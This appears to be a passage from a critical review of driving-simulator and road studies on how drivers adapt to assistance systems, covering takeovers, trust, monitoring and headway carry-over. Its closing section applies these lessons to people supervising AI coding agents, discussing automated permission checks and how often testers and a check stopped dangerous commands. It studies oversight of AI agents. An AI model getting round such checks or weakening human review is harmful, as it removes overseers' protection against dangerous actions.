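The analysis of time budgets by Liang, Calvert and van Lint uses an experiment with the same design and number of participants. Takeovers were safest and most comfortable when drivers had a buffer of about 5 to 6 s left after taking over. Because every request gave drivers 7 s, these drivers must have taken over within 1 to 2 s. They may have been more skillful or faced an easier situation. The experiment therefore cannot show that a slow driver would take over equally well with a longer budget. To find out, researchers would have to vary the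 budget.

In denser traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. A harder memory task also brought them closer to a collision, but did not significantly change how hard they braked or how sharply they steered.

The 2026 experiment *When Context Dominates* also found that the hazard mattered more than the secondary task. Its 38 participants responded to a takeover request by avoiding either a crashed vehicle or a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped. Before the request, they had held a conversation, done a memory task or had no secondary task. Maneuvers around the pedestrian were longer and more variable than those around the vehicle.

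This result has two weaknesses. The duration ran from the driver's first use of the controls until they had stopped or passed the hazard, so it leaves out the time they took to notice and respond, when distraction should matter most. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, too rarely to detect differences of a few tenths of a second. Avoiding a moving pedestrian may also require a longer maneuver than avoiding a stationary car, however attentive the driver is.

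In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to predict dangerous takeovers while they were happening. Their model simulates a driver who misjudges distances, reacts strongly to rapidly approaching objects, and needs time to turn a decision into movement. It updates its estimate of each limitation based on what the real driver does. In a test with 41 people, the model predicted dangerous takeovers more often and earlier than a version with fixed estimates.

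Such predictions could be useful because the usual checks are crude. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road is only weakly related to a safe takeover. A car that relies on these signs may return control to a driver who looks ready but has not yet understood the traffic.

### When a late takeover counts as adaptation

Three drivers might each brake a second later than they would in an ordinary car, for different reasons. One has stopped watching closely because the system has always worked. Another is busy with a task the experimenter assigned. The third has been watching the road but needs time to find the pedal and get used to controlling the car again.

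Supervising the system less closely is behavioral adaptation if the driver is supposed to supervise it, but following an experimenter's instructions is not. It is less clear whether difficulty in resuming driving counts. It fits the OECD's wide definition, but it would be misleading to say that a driver has adapted if they would be just as slow on their first attempt while trying their best. Telling such a driver to pay more attention would not help much, but an earlier warning might.

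Few takeover experiments can separate these causes. The Delft researchers assigned the memory task and the system allowed drivers to do it, so slow takeovers there are not evidence of adaptation. The 2013 experiment on ACC faults did not have this problem, but its procedure encouraged drivers to wait. Before each fault, they completed an otherwise identical drive in which ACC worked properly, including when the car ahead braked, so they had good reason to expect it to work again. If they switched ACC off too early, the experimenter asked them to turn it back on.

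Eye tracking can help show how much of a delay comes from looking elsewhere. De Winter and colleagues describe an experiment by Damböck and colleagues that measured the time from a driver's first glance at a hazard to pressing the brake. When the car ahead braked hard and the automation did not respond, drivers took 1.60 s with automated steering and speed and 0.85 s in manual driving. When an animal ran onto the road, the times were 1.51 and 0.94 s. The extra 0.6 to 0.75 s came after the drivers had looked at the hazard. They may have been waiting to see whether the car would brake, or needed longer to judge the situation and move their foot.

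Models of braking have the same difficulty. Many assume that a driver brakes after accumulating enough evidence from looming, the growth in the apparent size of the car ahead. Mole and colleagues describe work by Piccinini and colleagues in which drivers responded later to silent ACC failures than they did in manual driving. Two different changes to the model could reproduce the delay, and response times alone cannot show which is right. In one, evidence accumulates more slowly, as it might if the driver were inattentive. In the other, the driver ignores the looming they expect ACC to handle.

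*Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* compared regular users of ACC with people who had never used it. The 26 participants met a stationary vehicle on a simulated highway, once with ACC and once without it. The risk of collision was higher with ACC in both groups, and the researchers linked this to drivers' mental models more than to their trust in the system. If drivers had gradually come to supervise ACC less closely over months of use, the regular users should have done worse than the newcomers. But the groups were small, and regular users may also have learned some of the system's limits, which would have offset any loss of attention.

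Waiting to take back control is sometimes sensible. In a simulator study by Kircher and colleagues, 29 drivers tended to resume control when the automation was likely to reach its limits, and left it on when it could probably handle the situation. The thesis *Automation and the nature of driving* reports that drivers with adaptive cruise control (ACC) responded more slowly than unassisted drivers in a simulator, but in a field test they responded faster to a car that cut in. This may be because drivers on the road could choose when to use ACC, and may have turned it off when they expected trouble.

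To separate the causes of slow takeovers, an experimenter could expose four groups to the same hazard. One would drive manually, another would be paid to spot faults in the automation, a third would supervise it as they liked, and a fourth would do an assigned task. The difference in response time between the manual drivers and the paid observers would give an estimate of how hard it is to re-enter the driving task. Any further delay in the third group would be evidence of adaptation. The experimenter could use only each person's first takeover, when the failure is still a surprise.

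## Repeated use and driving after the system is switched off

Most simulator experiments observe people during their first hour or two with a system, when they are still learning what it does, but owners may use the same system for years. Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2020), in *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, cite a timetable by Martens and Jenssen that divides adaptation to driver assistance into a first encounter lasting a day, three or four weeks of learning, up to six months in which trust develops, and adjustments that can take two years. A single session covers only the first day. The timetable is rough, and Metz and colleagues expect drivers to learn faster when a system works continuously than when it intervenes occasionally.

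A single session can overstate or understate how much drivers will eventually adapt. First-time users in a simulator may let a risky situation develop to see how the car responds, or they may watch it more warily than an owner would. On real roads, AAA (2020) found that people driving their own cars did more secondary tasks with ACC and lane-keeping assistance on, while people driving cars lent to them for a four-week study did not, perhaps because they were still in a "novelty" phase.

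Repeated sessions show whether a change grows, levels off or disappears, as long as an unassisted group makes the same drives for comparison.

### Four drives in the federal simulator

A Federal Highway Administration study compared unassisted drivers with drivers who had lane-keeping assistance, cooperative adaptive cruise control, or both. Each group had 12 drivers, who drove a 30 km loop of four-lane highway in each of four sessions. On every drive they passed deer at the roadside, construction workers, and men loading a barrel onto a truck.

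In the first drive, one of these harmless sights turned into an emergency. Either a deer bolted across the road or the barrel rolled off the truck, and a car that kept its speed and course would hit it. Each driver faced the other emergency in the fourth drive. Drivers who were adapting should handle the second emergency worse than the first, while drivers who had only misunderstood the system should handle it better. The unassisted group shows how much people improve just from having been through one emergency.

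The clearest change was in where drivers looked. Averaged over all drives, they spent 88% of the time looking through the windshield and 9% looking inside the car. The groups did not differ in the first drive, but in the third and fourth, both groups with ACC looked through the windshield significantly more than the unassisted group. The unassisted drivers spent more time looking inside the car, probably at the speedometer. The ACC groups' gaze did not narrow, so they were not just staring straight ahead.

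A single session would not have shown this change. The benefit is modest, though, because "windshield" covers everything from the car ahead to the sky. The χ² values for the change across drives are also implausibly large (above 15,000), which suggests that the analysis treated every gaze sample as an independent observation. The comparisons between groups within each drive look more reasonable.

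Drivers with ACC kept a steadier speed in the second and third drives, which had no emergency. ACC is designed to keep speed steady, so this isn't adaptation. The two groups with lane-keeping assistance tended to stay closer to the middle of the lane, but the difference between groups was not quite significant (p = 0.081).

None of the systems clearly made people drive faster. Men averaged 45.6 mph with lane-keeping assistance alone and 47.4 mph without assistance, while women averaged 46.0 mph with it and 43.4 mph without. That fits the Delft result, in which guidance that acted only near the lane edge had no clear effect on speed.

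The report is inconsistent about how the ACC worked. It gives the speed limit as 40 mph in one place and 45 mph in another, and the groups with ACC averaged about 45 mph although the system supposedly held 40. Either the system was set to about 45 mph, or drivers overrode it with the accelerator much of the time. If they overrode it, they had less experience of letting the car control its speed than the researchers assumed.

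### Twenty crashes in every group

The researchers concluded that their results "paint an optimistic view" of driver assistance, partly because drivers' responses to emergencies did not get worse with experience. They reported crash rates as percentages, but numbers of drivers are easier to judge because each driver in a group of 12 accounts for 8.3 percentage points.

| Group | Crashed in first drive (of 12) | Crashed in fourth drive (of 12) | Total (of 24) |
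|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Lane-keeping assistance | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Cooperative ACC | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Both systems | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Every group crashed in 20 of its 24 emergencies. The group with both systems improved the most, as four of its drivers crashed the first time but not the second. Even that improvement could easily be due to chance (p = 0.125).

The crash counts could hardly have revealed adaptation to ACC, however strong it was. In the first emergency, 23 of the 24 drivers with ACC crashed, so only one could do worse in the second. The comparison between groups is too imprecise to help much either. In the last drive, nine drivers crashed with ACC alone and nine without assistance, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends about 35 percentage points in each direction.

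Average collision speed fell from 39.21 mph in the first drive to 38.91 mph in the fourth. This drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.083) and lowers the energy of a crash by about 1.5%. The researchers counted it in favor of the systems, but the averages include unassisted drivers, so they do not show that assistance helped.

In one contrary result, drivers with lane-keeping assistance alone were less likely to brake in the emergencies than the other three groups (p = 0.030). The researchers could not explain this and left it out of their abstract. They also wrote that this group was more likely to crash, but that was true only in the fourth drive.

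The difference in braking may be a coincidence. Drivers with both systems had the same lane-keeping assistance but did not show this difference. The researchers also seem to have singled out this group after seeing the results. If they had compared each of the four groups with the rest and corrected for the number of tests, p would have been about 0.12. Some drivers in this group may have tried to swerve instead of braking, but the researchers did not report steering in the emergencies. Even if the difference is real, it appeared in both emergencies, so it does not look like a habit that developed with use.

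Drivers' attitudes toward the systems stayed neutral from the first session to the last. The researchers describe this as unchanged trust, but they asked drivers how useful and satisfying the systems were, which is not quite the same. They also acknowledge that most drivers had just crashed when they completed the questionnaire the second time, which could have canceled out any growth in confidence.

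The four drives of about 25 minutes also total less than two hours, which is shorter than some single-session experiments. The optimistic reading is therefore reasonable for where drivers look, at least with ACC, but the experiment provides almost no evidence about emergencies.

### Commuting through a simulated city

Two simulator studies at the Technical University of Munich in 2024 used a much milder emergency. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute drives through a city, one or two days apart, and imagined they were going home after a busy day at work. The car's partial automation responded to traffic lights and pedestrians, and drivers could take their hands off the wheel. They had a tablet with videos and a quiz within reach. Cameras tracked their eyes, and the car warned them if they looked away for more than 5 s at a time or for 10 s in total within 30 s.

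For 22 of the drivers, the system worked perfectly until near the end of the last drive. In every drive, the other 23 encountered five situations that the system could not handle, such as certain left turns or heavy rain. Each time, the car displayed a message, sounded a signal, and switched the automation off 4 s later.

Among drivers with the flawless system, trust rose slightly during each of the first four drives and fell slightly before the next one, and both changes became smaller over time. Beggiato and colleagues had found something similar in a road test of a Level 1 system, where the trust of 15 drivers leveled off around the fifth of ten drives. Drivers in Munich who encountered the system's limits trusted it less overall, and their trust varied less.

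The evidence that monitoring declined is weaker. Drivers in both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no significant change over the five drives. The camera warnings probably prevented a large increase. Individual glances away from the road seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive, mainly among those with the flawless system, but the researchers did not test this statistically. Glances in that group were shorter again in the fifth drive, perhaps because participants knew it was the last one and expected something to happen.

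After about 19 minutes, the car did not slow down for a 10 km/h sign or for a construction barricade in its lane about 48 m further on, although the display still showed the automation as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had 5.8 s after reaching the sign to avoid a collision.

| Response to the failure | Flawless system until then (22 drivers) | Five limits in every drive (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
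| Came within 1.5 s of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

At 30 km/h, a car travels 12.5 m in 1.5 s, roughly the distance an alert driver needs to react and stop. Drivers who had encountered the system's limits responded significantly sooner (p = 0.039). They also had fewer close calls, but that difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.19 by a simple test).

The researchers concluded that experiencing a system's limits corrects excessive trust and keeps drivers monitoring the system. Practice could also explain the faster responses, because the drivers who had experienced the limits had gone through at least 20 requested takeovers before the failure, while the others had gone through none. Both groups had looked away from the road for about the same share of the time. The drivers who had experienced the limits looked at the instrument panel more, which the researchers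 interpret as better monitoring, but they may have been checking for takeover messages, which appeared there.

The researchers also recruited the two groups separately, half a year apart, instead of assigning people at random. In the second study, 20 of the 23 participants were male, and the average age was 28. The groups may have differed in ways unrelated to the system's limits.

The Munich studies also can't show that repeated use made anyone slower to respond. No one encountered the failure on the first day, and no one drove manually, so late responses might have been just as common among complete beginners. The researchers had asked participants to keep the automation on as much as possible, which gave them a reason to wait. The federal experiment included both comparisons, but almost no one could avoid its emergency, unlike the one in the Munich studies.

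Still, the difference in response times should concern carmakers. If encountering a system's limits keeps drivers prepared, by giving them practice or making them cautious, drivers will be less prepared as systems improve and hand back control less often. The Munich researchers recommend that cars warn of possible limits too often rather than attempt situations they may not be able to handle.

### Six sessions of conditional automation

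As part of L3Pilot, a European project on automated driving, Metz and colleagues studied a system that drivers did not have to supervise. Thirty people drove on a motorway in a moving-base simulator on six days. They could turn the automation on and off as they wished and do other things while it was on. When it reached a limit, it gave them 15 s to take over.

In *Repeated Usage of an L3 Motorway Chauffeur*, drivers trusted the system more and felt safer as they gained experience. Between the first and fourth sessions, they also paid less attention to the road and spent more time on other activities, especially ones that needed both hands. Their ratings suggest that monitoring changed more than trust did. On a scale that apparently ran from −1 to 3, agreement with a statement about trusting the system rose from 1.72 in the first session to 2.00 in the last, while agreement with one about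 increased monitoring of the surroundings fell from 0.80 to 0.07.

The system allowed drivers to look away, so these changes are mostly what its designers intended. Harmful adaptation would show up in the takeovers, which did not get worse. But 15 s is a generous warning, and the researchers deliberately avoided critical situations, so a driver who had become a second or two slower would still have managed easily. In a week-long simulator study at Nottingham, drivers took longer to resume control on each visit. Partial automation seems to produce a similar mixture of learning and disengagement on real roads. *Finding windows of opportunity* reports that drivers answered attention alerts faster over time but looked away from the road more.

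Wörle and Metz report in *Misuse or abuse of automation?* that half of the participants slept at some point in what appears to be the same experiment, which Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) expanded to 61 drivers. The rules of conditional automation do not permit sleep, because the driver must be able to take over. However, the schedule made sleep more likely, since two of the six drives were monotonous and lasted 90 minutes, and one of those began at 6 a.m.

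### Following distance after an automated convoy

If a driver who follows closely with ACC on keeps the same short gap after switching it off, the system can no longer brake for them. This carry-over effect could therefore be more dangerous than the adaptation that occurs while the system is working.

Researchers at Aachen and Würzburg tested whether the effects of driving in an automated convoy, where cars follow one another very closely to save fuel and road space, carry over to manual driving. Nineteen people first drove manually for 12 km behind a car traveling at 100 km/h. An automated system then steered and kept them 0.3 s, or 8 m, behind that car for 33 km, about 20 minutes. Then the car in front pulled away, and participants took over and chose their own distance for another 12 km. The researchers left the first 2 km of each manual stretch out of their analysis. A comparison group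 of 22 people drove the whole way manually.

In *Do drivers change their manual car-following behaviour after automated car-following?*, Louw, Goncalves and colleagues (2020) at Leeds used less extreme gaps on a city road. They analyzed data from 28 people who drove manually and then alternated between about five minutes of automation and five minutes of manual driving. The automation kept 0.5 s behind the car ahead in one half of the experiment and 1.5 s in the other.

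| Experiment | Gap kept by the automation | Manual headway before | Manual headway after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy, 100 km/h | 0.3 s | 2.7 s (75 m) | 2.1 s (58 m) |
| Leeds, up to 64 km/h | 0.5 s | 3.8 s (68 m) | about 2.5 s (45 m) |
| Leeds, up to 64 km/h | 1.5 s | 3.8 s (68 m) | about 2.9 s (52 m) |

The distances for Leeds assume drivers were traveling at the speed limit. In both experiments, most drivers still left a reasonable gap after the automation was switched off. In the convoy experiment, however, the average minimum headway fell from 1.5 to 1.1 s, and a few drivers went as low as 0.5 s, or 14 m.

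Only the convoy researchers measured how long the change lasted. Headway was shortest soon after the automation ended and then grew steadily. After about 10 km, or six minutes, it had returned to its level just before the automation began.

This recovery is good evidence that the automation caused the change. Headway had already been shrinking during the first manual stretch, so if people had just been getting used to the simulator, it should have kept shrinking or leveled off. In the comparison group, headway increased over the drive. However, the researchers did not randomly assign that group; they added it later, in a different city, and its members were five years younger on average.

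After the automation, drivers wandered more within the lane, with the standard deviation of lane position rising from 0.18 to 0.22 m. It rose in the comparison group as well, so the likely cause was the long, dull drive rather than another carry-over effect. An earlier simulator study of truck drivers had found more wandering after an automated convoy, and tiredness may have been responsible there too.

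The short gap influenced the convoy drivers even though more than 80% of them called it very close and over half found the system highly uncomfortable. Two thirds still thought it at least more safe than unsafe. After 20 minutes at 8 m, a gap of 50 m may look large. Drivers may also have learned that nothing bad happens at short distances, as Kovordányi's account of adaptation suggests. A quick recovery is compatible with both explanations.

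### How much of the Leeds effect was carry-over?

The Leeds experiment had no group that drove manually throughout, and the manual baseline always came first. Louw and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline headway of 3.8 s was longer than is usual on real roads, possibly because participants were not yet used to the simulator. Practice may therefore explain some of the roughly one-second reduction in headway.

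Headway was 0.35 s shorter after the 0.5 s gap than after the 1.5 s gap, or about 6 m at the speed limit. Practice cannot explain this difference, because half of the participants experienced the short gap first and half the long one. The difference is much smaller than the total reduction and only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Drivers also ended up following about 0.3 s closer if there was a car ahead when they took over than if they caught up with a new car later. This resembles the TNO experiment in which people settled on a much shorter headway when they started from a short one. Drivers who take over behind another car start with the gap the automation has left, and may adjust it only until it feels acceptable.

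Half of the Leeds participants had to do a touchscreen task during the automation, while the rest were free to watch the road. Headway shrank about equally in both groups. Louw and colleagues infer that drivers don't need to watch the gap continuously to be influenced by it. Those with the task may have glanced up now and then, and everyone could see the car ahead for some seconds between the request to take over and the takeover. But one would also expect equal reductions if much of the change came from practice.

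The claim that drivers did not notice the change is less certain than it seems. Participants disagreed about whether the automation had affected their driving. After the automation had kept a short gap of 0.5 s, 92% correctly said that they had not kept the same distance themselves, as their own gap was about 2.5 s.

Louw and colleagues also found a negative correlation (r = −0.34) between drivers' belief that they had changed and their headway after the longer gap, and concluded that people believed the opposite of what they had done. But if headway was recorded as in the rest of the paper, where a negative change means a shorter gap, the drivers who reported a change tended to follow more closely, which contradicts that conclusion.

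### Speed, steering and longer exposure

Drivers can also carry over other habits. In Levitan and Bloomfield's simulator study of an automated highway, people who took over at high speed went on to drive much faster than the limit in the ordinary lane. The evidence on lane-keeping systems is mixed. In a simulator, Miller found changes that outlasted the assistance, while Breyer and colleagues found no harmful ones on real roads.

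It is less clear whether carry-over increases with exposure. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues write in *Automation Aftereffects* that simulator studies suggest longer periods of automation lead to worse manual driving afterward, but those periods are short compared with months of ownership. Metz, Wörle and colleagues report in *L3/L4 long-term study about user experiences* that the L3Pilot researchers reviewed their project's evidence on driving immediately after automation, including the Leeds experiment, and concluded that it was not yet clear whether or how automation affects that driving.

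The simplest precaution for following distance is to have automated cars keep a longer gap, as Louw and colleagues recommend. Even a small carry-over effect matters more if it lasts. In the convoy experiment, drivers took six minutes to recover after only 20 minutes of automation, and a habit built up over months may take longer to fade.

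## How far the results carry to real roads and to supervising AI agents

Suppose people in a simulator drive faster, look away more or take over late when they have an assistance system. Anyone who concludes from this that the system makes real roads more dangerous is relying on four premises:

1. The change is real. The system caused it, and chance, practice or the experimenter's instructions did not.
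2. It also occurs on the road.
3. It lasts after the system has stopped being new.
4. It takes away more safety than the system directly adds.

The argument needs all four premises. A reader who is 80% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 41% sure of the conclusion (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The opposite conclusion, that a system is safe because drivers in a simulator did not adapt to it, requires an experiment that could have detected adaptation. The federal four-session experiment could hardly have detected it in its emergencies.

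### Relative and absolute validity

A simulator has absolute validity for a measure if drivers produce the same values in it as on the road. It has relative validity if a change in conditions moves the measure in the same direction in both places, and ideally by a similar amount. For example, drivers in a simulator might average 106 km/h without steering guidance and 113 km/h with it, while drivers on a real road average 98 and 103 km/h. The simulator would lack absolute validity for speed because the values differ, but it would have relative validity because guidance makes people drive faster in both places.

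Relative validity is enough to show that an effect also occurs on the road. Weighing the effect against a system's benefit also requires knowing how large the effect is, and in this example the increase is 2 km/h larger in the simulator than on the road.

A simulator can be valid for one measure and not for another, so it makes little sense to call one "validated" without naming the measure. In the paired ABS experiments in Iowa and Ohio, few drivers steered themselves off the road in the simulator or on the test track, but people pressed the brake pedal much harder in the simulator. Jamson and Smith (2003), in *Are You Used To It Yet?*, pointed out that aviation authorities regulate flight simulators, whereas driving researchers had no standard test of validity.

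### Learning to brake in a simulator

Jamson and Smith studied braking, which is hard to simulate because a fixed seat can't give the driver any feeling of slowing down. Boer and colleagues had earlier found that drivers slow at a nearly constant rate on a test track but brake unevenly in a simulator, even one with a moving base.

As a baseline, 48 people drove a Ford Mondeo around a test track at 40 mph (64 km/h). On two of nine laps, a traffic light turned red when the car was 58 m from the stop line. A driver who takes one second to react has 40 m left and must brake at about 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. In the fixed-base simulator at Leeds, two groups of 24 then stopped at the same light ten times. Only one group had driven the simulator before, in earlier studies. The researchers had matched the simulated car's brakes to the Mondeo's, so differences in braking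 should have come from the drivers.

Comparing speeds at each point along the road revealed no effect of practice. Jamson and Smith therefore fitted a curve to each stop:

speed = β₀ + β₁ × distance + β₂ × distance²

Jamson and Smith measured smoothness by R², the share of the variation in speed that the fitted curve explains. A steady stop gives a value close to 1, and pressing the brake, releasing it and pressing again lowers the value. Compared with the track drivers, experienced simulator drivers braked less smoothly in their first four stops, and newcomers did so in their first three. After that, the differences were no longer significant. Jamson and Smith concluded that drivers can adapt in as few as five or six stops, and that the experienced group had lost whatever they had learned before.

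The conclusion is plausible for smoothness, but R² does not measure how early or how hard someone brakes. Finding no significant difference between groups of this size also doesn't prove that simulator and track braking were the same.

The result matters for experiments on adaptive cruise control (ACC) because ACC does much of the braking, so participants who use it may reach the staged emergency with fewer practice stops than the unassisted group. If they then brake clumsily, this may look like adaptation to ACC when they have only had less practice with the simulator's brakes. Giving everyone six or more firm stops before the measured drive would largely remove the problem.

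### Small samples and guessing the purpose

Small experiments miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Suppose the true effect of steering guidance is a 3 km/h increase in speed. An experiment like the one at Delft, with 24 drivers, would have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a significant increase, and the experiments that did find one would report about 5.5 km/h on average. If significant results attract more attention than nonsignificant ones, readers will overestimate the effect.

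Participants may also guess what the researchers are looking for. Someone who drives the same road with and without a new device will almost certainly realize that the study is about the device, and may drive faster to show that it works or more carefully to seem responsible. People who experience only one condition have fewer clues. Researchers can also conceal the study's purpose, as some did when they lent cars to 12 Ohio commuters to study ABS. A simpler precaution is to ask participants afterward what they thought the study was about.

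### No danger, but a hazard in every session

Nobody gets hurt in a simulator, so participants can safely wait to see what the system does. They also encounter hazards far more often than drivers do on the road. In a combined year of driving with ABS, the Ohio commuters activated it only once in anything like an emergency. Simulator participants often face an emergency within half an hour, and many probably expect one.

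Because a simulator poses no danger, drivers should take more risks in it than on real roads. But they also expect a hazard, which should make them more watchful than they would be on the way to work. These biases have opposite effects and nobody knows how large they are, so researchers can't correct simulator results with a standard adjustment.

### More alert on a real highway

Some road evidence differs sharply from what simulators suggest. In the Federal Highway Administration's *The Effects of Vehicle Automation on Driver Engagement* (2021), Weaver and Roldan had 48 people drive 45 km on a Virginia highway twice, once with ACC and once without it. Half did the drive with ACC first. About every two minutes, a sound prompted them to report whether they had just been thinking about driving or something else.

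Men's minds wandered about as often with ACC as without it, and women's wandered less often with it. Drivers also had more skin-conductance responses with ACC, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of alertness, although their heart rates did not change. They steered more steadily with ACC. Drivers who had no car to follow, and so could choose their speed, drove more slowly on average with ACC. Those who followed a car driven by an experimenter kept a longer gap with ACC, but the system was maintaining that gap.

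Weaver and Roldan suggest that simulator participants may test a system's limits because they can't crash, while people who try an unfamiliar system in real traffic take extra care. Two thirds of their drivers were very unfamiliar with ACC. Another explanation is that ACC keeps drivers involved because they still have to steer. That fits the Leeds experiment, in which ACC alone hardly increased DVD watching.

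The study has artificial features of its own. Asking drivers about their thoughts every two minutes probably kept their minds from wandering. Drivers without a car to follow had an experimenter in the back seat, which would discourage most people from speeding. Skin responses can also come from nervousness, which may fade after a beginner has owned such a car for a while.

*Driver arousal and workload under partial vehicle automation* (2020) reports on a road study in which 28 people drove a Cadillac, a Tesla and a Volvo with and without partial automation. Their heart rate, brain activity and performance on a secondary task did not differ between the two conditions. In many simulator experiments, workload dropped steeply when steering and speed were automated, so at least the drop in workload seems to depend on the setting.

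The Department for Transport's 2026 review covers 59 academic studies of partial automation published since 2017. It concludes that drivers using these systems are less attentive and less aware of their surroundings than in manual driving, and that they often overestimate what the system can do. It found mixed evidence on workload. The reviewers call for more road studies, with larger samples, comparison groups and longer practice. They warn against applying the findings too readily to newer systems that start maneuvers by themselves.

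### How owners take over

Naturalistic studies record people driving their own cars, usually without an experimenter or a staged hazard. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of takeovers by 364 drivers of 99 vehicle models. They excluded cases in which the driver only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a light, and cases they could not classify, which left 6,206.

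Most simulator experiments on takeovers start with a request from the car, but these drivers usually acted first. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had begun to intervene before the system switched off. We can learn little about such cases from the time budget after a request, because the driver has already decided that something is wrong.

Wang and Zhou also examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, time to collision reached its lowest point an average of about 1.2 s after the system switched off. This supports the simulator finding that the danger continues after the driver takes over. It doesn't show that automation made the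 drivers slow to react, because when a car is already closing in, time to collision tends to keep falling until the brakes take effect, whoever was in control before.

The data overrepresent attentive drivers. They come from cars with special recording equipment, some owned by volunteers who are probably more interested in the technology than most owners. They also miss drivers who should have taken over but never did, because there was no takeover to record. So the clips show that many owners supervise actively, but they can't be used to estimate how many don't.

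### Whether the change lasts

Weaver and Roldan's drivers were as new to ACC as most simulator participants, so their study can't show what owners do after a year. The researchers warn that mind wandering may increase as distrust fades. The Department for Transport's reviewers found that trust generally grew with familiarity, and they too call for studies that follow drivers over time.

A first drive on a real highway could therefore understate adaptation. Repeated drives provide stronger evidence for a gradual decline in supervision than for a gradual increase in speed, mainly because few long studies have let drivers choose their speed.

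### Whether it outweighs the benefit

A rough calculation for steering guidance shows how much depends on the size of the change. If guidance halved the deaths that involve leaving the lane, which make up 54% of US traffic deaths by the estimate Miller cites, it would reduce the total by 27%. At 3% more accidents for each extra 1 km/h, the 7.6 km/h increase at Delft would raise the total by about 25%. The net effect would be

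0.73 × 1.25 ≈ 0.91

or 9% fewer deaths. Drivers would have to speed up by more than 10 km/h to cancel the benefit entirely.

All of these inputs are uncertain. Deaths rise faster with speed than accidents do, which makes the calculation too optimistic. But the Delft drivers stayed between the cones better even at their higher speed, so the calculation partly counts the harm from speeding twice. If the increase on an ordinary road were only 3 km/h, the same calculation would give 20% fewer deaths.

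Crash records can't yet settle such questions for partial automation. Wang and Zhou write that researchers are only beginning to measure these systems' effects in crash records. Cars with partial automation often have automatic emergency braking as well, and a record may not show whether the automation was on. Drivers also tend to use partial automation on the safest roads. Interstates have far fewer deaths per mile than many rural roads, so a system that people used only on interstates could look very safe without preventing any crashes. ABS was easier to study because researchers could compare the same models before and after they got it, but they still disagreed for years about why the benefit was so small.

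### Supervising an AI agent

An AI agent is a program that uses tools, such as a command line or an email account, to carry out tasks for someone. Coding agents like Anthropic's Claude Code write software and run commands, and they can ask the developer's permission before each action. Increasingly, an automated check decides instead and blocks only what it judges dangerous. It is tempting to predict from the driving research that people will supervise agents less carefully once they have such a safeguard. The prediction has its own premises:

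- The user knows about the safeguard.
- The user can choose how closely to supervise.
- The user gains something by supervising less.
- The user believes that the safeguard covers more than it does.

People are likely to relax when they know about a safeguard, can choose how carefully to check, and gain something by checking less. This is harmful mainly when they overestimate the safeguard, since a user who knows exactly what it catches can stop checking for those things with little risk.

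Many developers clearly have the knowledge, the choice and the motive. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on most plans would use an automated check called auto mode from August 14. Users notice it because most permission prompts disappear. At one customer, the check blocks something in about 10% of sessions, so developers there see it act far more often than the Ohio commuters felt their ABS activate.

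For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that people adjust their oversight to the stakes, their trust in the agent and the time they have. Some set limits in advance, while others watch the agent work or review the result. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally and An (2026) saw a similar pattern in 20 students, who gave an agent wide freedom on low-stakes tasks but wanted to confirm anything irreversible.

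Supervising agents is also tiring. In a survey of 203 developers reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 83% said that agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding.

### How approval changes with experience

The best data on experience come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Over the same range of experience, users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

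Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which beginners check each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users would then be more like a driver who watches the road with adaptive cruise control on than one who picks up a phone.

The figures have less flattering explanations. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt it. Common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing information or corrections (32%) and because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%), so a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people are catching dangerous actions. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start than those who gave up early. Following the same users over time would distinguish between these explanations.

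Users who turned off approvals were also removing a safeguard rather than responding to one, much like drivers who disable an annoying alarm. The data show that trust or impatience grows with use, as in several driving studies, but they don't show that protection makes people careless.

### A check that catches more than people do

Anthropic also ran a test that resembles a simulator experiment. It had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code in a practice environment and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

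| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

With the check in place, 110 dangerous commands would have gone through if the testers had also reviewed every command, and 116 if they had stopped reviewing altogether. Giving up human review would correspond to an f of about −0.01 in Evans's formula, because the reviewers added almost nothing to the check. Drivers are much better at driving than the testers were at reviewing, so more safety would be lost if they left the driving to the car.

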